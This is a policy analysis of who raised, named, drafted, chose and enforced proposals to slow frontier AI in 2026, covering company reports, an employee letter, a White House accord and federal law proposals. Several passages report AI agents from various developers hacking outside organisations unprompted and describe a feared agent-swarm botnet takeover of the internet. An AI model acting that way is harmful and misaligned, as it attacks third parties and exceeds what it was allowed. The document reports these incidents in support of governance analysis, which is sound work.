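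SB 1047 shows how hard real cases are to classify. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. The bill's author accepted some of them, and Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that such rules should be federal. Newsom vetoed the bill. A sceptic can say Anthropic weakened the bill before praising it, while a defender can say it made the bill more workable and then supported it when a major competitor didn't.

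Anthropic's internal estimates of each version's cost would help to settle this. So would its private messages to legislators, because a company that wanted to kill the bill would have had little reason to keep working to pass it after winning its amendments. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, which lets a member praise a bill in public while its fees help to defeat it. Officials could publish what each company and association asked for in meetings. One of the experts expected such disclosure to help only slightly, but it would at least show when a company and its association were asking for different things.

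## How agenda-setting power is divided: the case of slowing AI development

A lobbyist who asks for a reporting deadline of 72 hours instead of 24 is arguing about a rule that officials have already decided to write. Somebody had to get incident reporting onto the agenda first. Setting an agenda, in this wide sense, takes five acts:

- raising an issue, so that people with power treat it as a question they have to answer;
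- naming it, which means choosing the words that tell everyone what it is about;
- drafting the options;
- choosing among them;
- enforcing the choice.

A single actor rarely performs all five. The question of whether to slow frontier AI is a useful example. In 2026 it went from a company report to a proposal for federal law in under six months, and most of the texts are public.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
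|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic publishes a report on AI that builds AI |
| July to September | The public learns that models from four developers have hacked outside organisations |
| 28 July | Employees of AI companies publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace, and Altman agrees |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord, and President Trump orders agencies to say "Super Intelligence" |
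| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes a law that could block training runs, and OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence |

### Who raised the issue

People have called for a slowdown since at least 2023. Amodei didn't support these calls then because he thought researchers would learn too little from the weak models of the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

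By June 2026, Anthropic had changed its position. Its report *When AI Builds Itself* warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a critical analysis from Fudan University, says the report proposed that leading developers coordinate to slow or pause frontier training. Well-resourced developers in several countries would have to take part, and each would need a way to check on the others.

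Few people in the industry took this up. Two days earlier, OpenAI had argued that AI showed only early signs of improving itself, and that elected governments, not a single company, should set the pace of development. Anthropic itself released two new models five days after its report.

The July letter had much broader support. It launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon had 1,224, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But the signatories included senior lab leaders. Notebookcheck lists Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Meta's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

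This makes it hard to say who influenced whom. If a thousand researchers signed first and their bosses followed, the researchers probably put pressure on the bosses. If the bosses agreed first, the researchers could sign without risking their careers. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, and their records of who agreed to sign and when would help settle the question.

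The issue had already been raised before the summer's incidents made it harder to ignore. On 21 July, nearly seven weeks after Anthropic's report, OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists further cases involving models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. Google disclosed its case only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

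Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for his September essay. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build newer AI systems. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Altman agreed with the essay, but it may not have persuaded him, since he had already said on 29 July that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The essay may still have influenced which specific promise he made and when.

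### From "pause" to "pace", and from AI to SI

Anthropic's June report had discussed slowing or pausing AI development. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It asked only for the ability to slow down later and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, didn't call for a stop or a pause. That is a much weaker request than the one in June, and this is probably one reason so many people could sign.

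Amodei used the letter's phrase in a stronger sense. He wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, but that pacing doesn't mean halting training. Musk replied that "Dario is right". Altman promised to match the first of Amodei's three steps, giving outside evaluators employee-like access. He also said that the shift towards safety would have a cost, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). But neither he nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. "Pacing" is easy to agree with because people can take it to mean anything from an extra round of tests to a two-year delay.

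The White House also tried to set the vocabulary when Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence", or "SI". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that Trump wanted a more positive term. Researchers already used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, which many of them fear, so the order applied the same name to ordinary chatbots. Altman was using the older meaning when he called in November for limits on how smart superintelligence can get.

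The new name changed letterheads, the testing centre's initials and what Musk planned to call his company. No public evidence shows that it changed a decision about training, testing or releasing a model. The order also called for officials to propose a new federal definition within 60 days. The definition could matter more than the name, because if Congress used a narrow one in a safety law, it would determine which models the law covered.

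So far "pacing" has been the more influential name. It gave rival executives a position they could share, although they might have found another word for it.

### What the accord left out

Amodei's second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress. The third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Seventeen days after he published the plan, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

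The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers of controls and audits. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

| Amodei's September plan | The accord |
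|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company with ongoing, employee-like access | An outside auditor or evaluator, without a stated level of access |
| Governments require other companies to match this | It "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves |
| Common safety standards | Companies meet to establish standards and best practices |
| Limits on the rate of AI progress | None |
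| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Not among the four layers |

The accord kept outside checks in a weaker form and left out the pace of development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The accord also includes the internal team and the board committee, which were not among Amodei's three steps.

The accord could still slow a company down indirectly. The company has promised to fix any monitor that an auditor finds doesn't work, and the repairs would take engineers away from building the next model. But a company with excellent controls could develop models twice as fast without breaking the accord.

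Trump had already rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This is a likely reason the accord has no clause on the pace of AI development. A company may have proposed one that the White House struck out, or the companies may have expected a refusal and proposed nothing, which would be a case of anticipated reactions. Earlier drafts of the accord would show which happened.

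The White House acted separately on the third step, setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also credited the accord with advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators, but did not say it advocated similar steps on pace.

The next body with a drafting role was the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). TechRadar says its work covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches. That list doesn't include the pace of AI development, but the force must also examine the appropriate federal response to rapidly advancing AI, which could include pace. If its 120-day deadline runs from the announcement, its recommendations are due around 1 February 2027. Officials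 can extend its work or transfer it elsewhere.

### Two proposals on 30 November

The accord had dropped the question of how fast AI should be developed, but Amodei's proposals became stricter. In June, he had compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted mandatory outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government power to block or reverse releases. He wrote that stricter measures might become necessary, but "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves".

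In November he outlined a federal law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Companies would have to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). His June proposal had focused on blocking a model's deployment.

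Johnson describes two ways in which Amodei's law could slow development. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block the training and deployment of models until their safeguards are good enough. Amodei prefers the second because it would let companies that build adequate safeguards sooner resume sooner. For example, if two companies reach a threshold on the same day, and one needs two months to build adequate safeguards while the other needs six, the first can resume training four months earlier. A limit on computing power would hold both back equally, however careful they were.

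The limit would be easier to enforce, though, because inspectors can measure computing power without judging whether a model is safe. Blocking models that reach a threshold requires an agency that can make that judgment. Amodei suggested CAISI, which would need new legal powers, a much bigger budget and more independence from the White House. A company might also choose weak tests to avoid reaching a threshold, as GovAI feared would happen under Anthropic's old policy.

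In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi raises a similar concern that companies could write one version of their risk assessments for regulators and keep another for themselves, as Anthropic did with its frameworks. The essay also quotes two conditions that would limit what companies gain from a federal law. States could still pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies that complied with the law could still be sued for negligence.

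A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published a proposal. They wanted limits, which could be relaxed over time, on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wanted proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each capability threshold. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* notes that, unlike Amodei, they didn't mention laws or government action. In June, OpenAI wanted elected governments to determine the pace. It may still want that, but in its November text it asks developers to agree on standards among themselves.

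OpenAI also proposed a measure. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that it considers perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

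A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a better one that gives each a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. A standard could forbid going below a perplexity of 4 without certain safeguards.

A model's perplexity depends on the test text, so whoever picks the text has a lot of influence over the limit. Perplexity can also miss skills that a model learns after pretraining. For example, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article. Other evaluations would have to detect such skills, and someone would have to decide how much those evaluations count.

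None of these texts took up the strongest option, a moratorium on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute called for one in a 2025 open letter that had more than 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety. That is about 40 times as many as signed "Pacing the Frontier", but the letter's signatories didn't run AI companies. A moratorium may also have lacked support among voters. In a poll reported in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, likely voters strongly preferred guardrails to either a ban or no regulation, though an advocacy group's sister organisation ran the poll.

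### Who chose, and who could enforce a choice

Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. In this invented version, the numbers show how good each outcome is for a company:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains one point by racing. If both companies therefore race, each gets 1 point, although each would have had 3 if both had slowed down. A penalty for racing of more than one point would make slowing down the better choice in both columns. The accord contains no penalty and no request to slow down.

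The real payoffs are less stark than this, at least for short delays, since Anthropic and OpenAI both held back training in the autumn without a rival promising to do the same. OpenAI said its pause had a "real competitive cost". But a delay of a few weeks doesn't show that either company would accept a year-long one.

Until then, development had been speeding up. A few weeks before Amodei's November essay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. The estimate shows that five months of reports, letters and essays had not yet slowed the company that argued hardest for a slowdown, but it doesn't show that the delay to pretraining failed, because the delay had not yet taken full effect.

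The White House had chosen to reject a slowdown, though it had the means to enforce one. In June it used export controls against two Anthropic models, in an order that came at 5:23 on a Friday afternoon, according to *AI #173*. The government's stated reason was a jailbreak. It could stop a model within hours over a risk that worried it, but it is unclear whether a court would let it use the same controls to slow a whole industry.

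### The case against slowing down

The main objection to slowing down is competition with China. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead if Chinese developers kept going. But in September he hoped for "an extra year or two", which is longer than the whole lead. His plan works only if China slows down too, or if other measures hold it back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against developers who train their models on American models' answers without permission.

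Those measures make Chinese cooperation harder. Alberto quotes a Chinese reply that described Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called it an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. A government that believes this has little reason to let foreigners inspect its data centres. thezvi answers that the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further on its own. If Chinese developers rely heavily on American models to improve their own, an American slowdown would slow them too.

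Some critics doubt the danger. In June the AI researcher Gary Marcus called Anthropic's report a "bait and switch" because its main evidence was about faster programming under human supervision, which is very different from AI improving itself. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that physical limits would hold back self-improvement. Agents later attacked real companies without being told to, which weakened the case for complacency. METR's estimate also suggests that AI is speeding up AI research considerably. But Marcus's distinction still holds, because AI can double its developers' speed without replacing them.

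Others suspect the companies' motives. Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock market listing on 1 June, three days before the report. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would suppress cheaper open-source competitors. He also said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

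*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a better version of this argument, which doesn't require Amodei to be insincere. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. But Anthropic is winning that race, and a slowdown could preserve its position, so Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei answered in November that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. His proposed law would give the government the final decision, although the leader of one company wrote the first draft.

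### How the five acts are divided

The table is only a rough generalisation from this case and the earlier ones, because slowing AI is an unusual issue. Companies rarely ask for limits on their own main activity, and an issue they disliked would probably have been harder to get onto the agenda.

| Actor | Raising | Naming | Drafting | Choosing | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leadership | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong, for its own company | Strong, for its own company |
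| Safety staff and other employees | Strong when many act together | Some | Some | Weak | Some, in emergencies |
| White House | Strong | Some | Strong | Strong | Strong, through export controls |
| Legislators | Strong | Some | Strong | Strong, if they can pass a law | Weak |
| EU AI Office | Some | Some | Strong | Some | Strong, in the EU |
| Government testing offices | Some, through their findings | Weak | Some | Weak | None |
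| Courts | Weak | Some, through legal definitions | None | Some, between legal arguments | Strong |
| Press | Strong | Strong | Weak | None | None |
| Civil society | Strong | Some | Some | None | Weak, mainly through lawsuits |
| Governments without frontier companies | Some | Weak | Some | Some, for their own markets | Some, in their own markets |

Actors outside the companies and governments can raise and name issues, but only a few can make or enforce decisions. The Wall Street Journal got Google to disclose an incident by asking about it, but it couldn't make Google change a test. The two non-profits behind the July letter helped put pacing on the agenda, but the accord that the companies and the White House produced two months later did not include it.

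Job candidates also have influence, which the table doesn't show. Amodei says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. thezvi points out that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, so other companies may get a false impression of what matters to recruits.

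Legislators did little about the pace of AI development in 2026, but they may do more. Democrats won a majority in the November midterm elections after a campaign in which many voters turned against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's political influence. Their leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised to make AI regulation a top priority, though that regulation could still address child safety or electricity prices instead of training runs.

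Governments without frontier companies can face the consequences of decisions they had no part in. In September the research group Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website, though it couldn't confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. Canada can protest, investigate or restrict a product at home, but it has no say over how an American company isolates its next training run.

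### Military use, an issue that the accord left out

Early in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed another open letter. They urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on how armed forces may use AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

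The letter had almost as many signatures as "Pacing the Frontier" had at its launch, but a very different result. On 1 May the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks for lawful operational purposes. That wording doesn't rule out either of the uses Anthropic had refused, as long as they are legal. The September accord listed cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking as areas to monitor, but not military use. Amodei had proposed accountability rules for autonomous weapons in June, but none of his five principles in November is about such weapons.

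The press covered the issue widely, but drafters left it out of the documents that might become rules. The omission resembles the nondecisions that Bachrach and Baratz described, because employees had raised a grievance and there was a visible obstacle to acting on it. The government would have had to restrict itself as a customer, and it had just punished a company for trying to restrict it. Drafters may also have had a more innocent reason, since Congress can deal with weapons and surveillance in defence laws. That reason will look much weaker if neither Congress nor the Pentagon takes up the limits the employees asked for.
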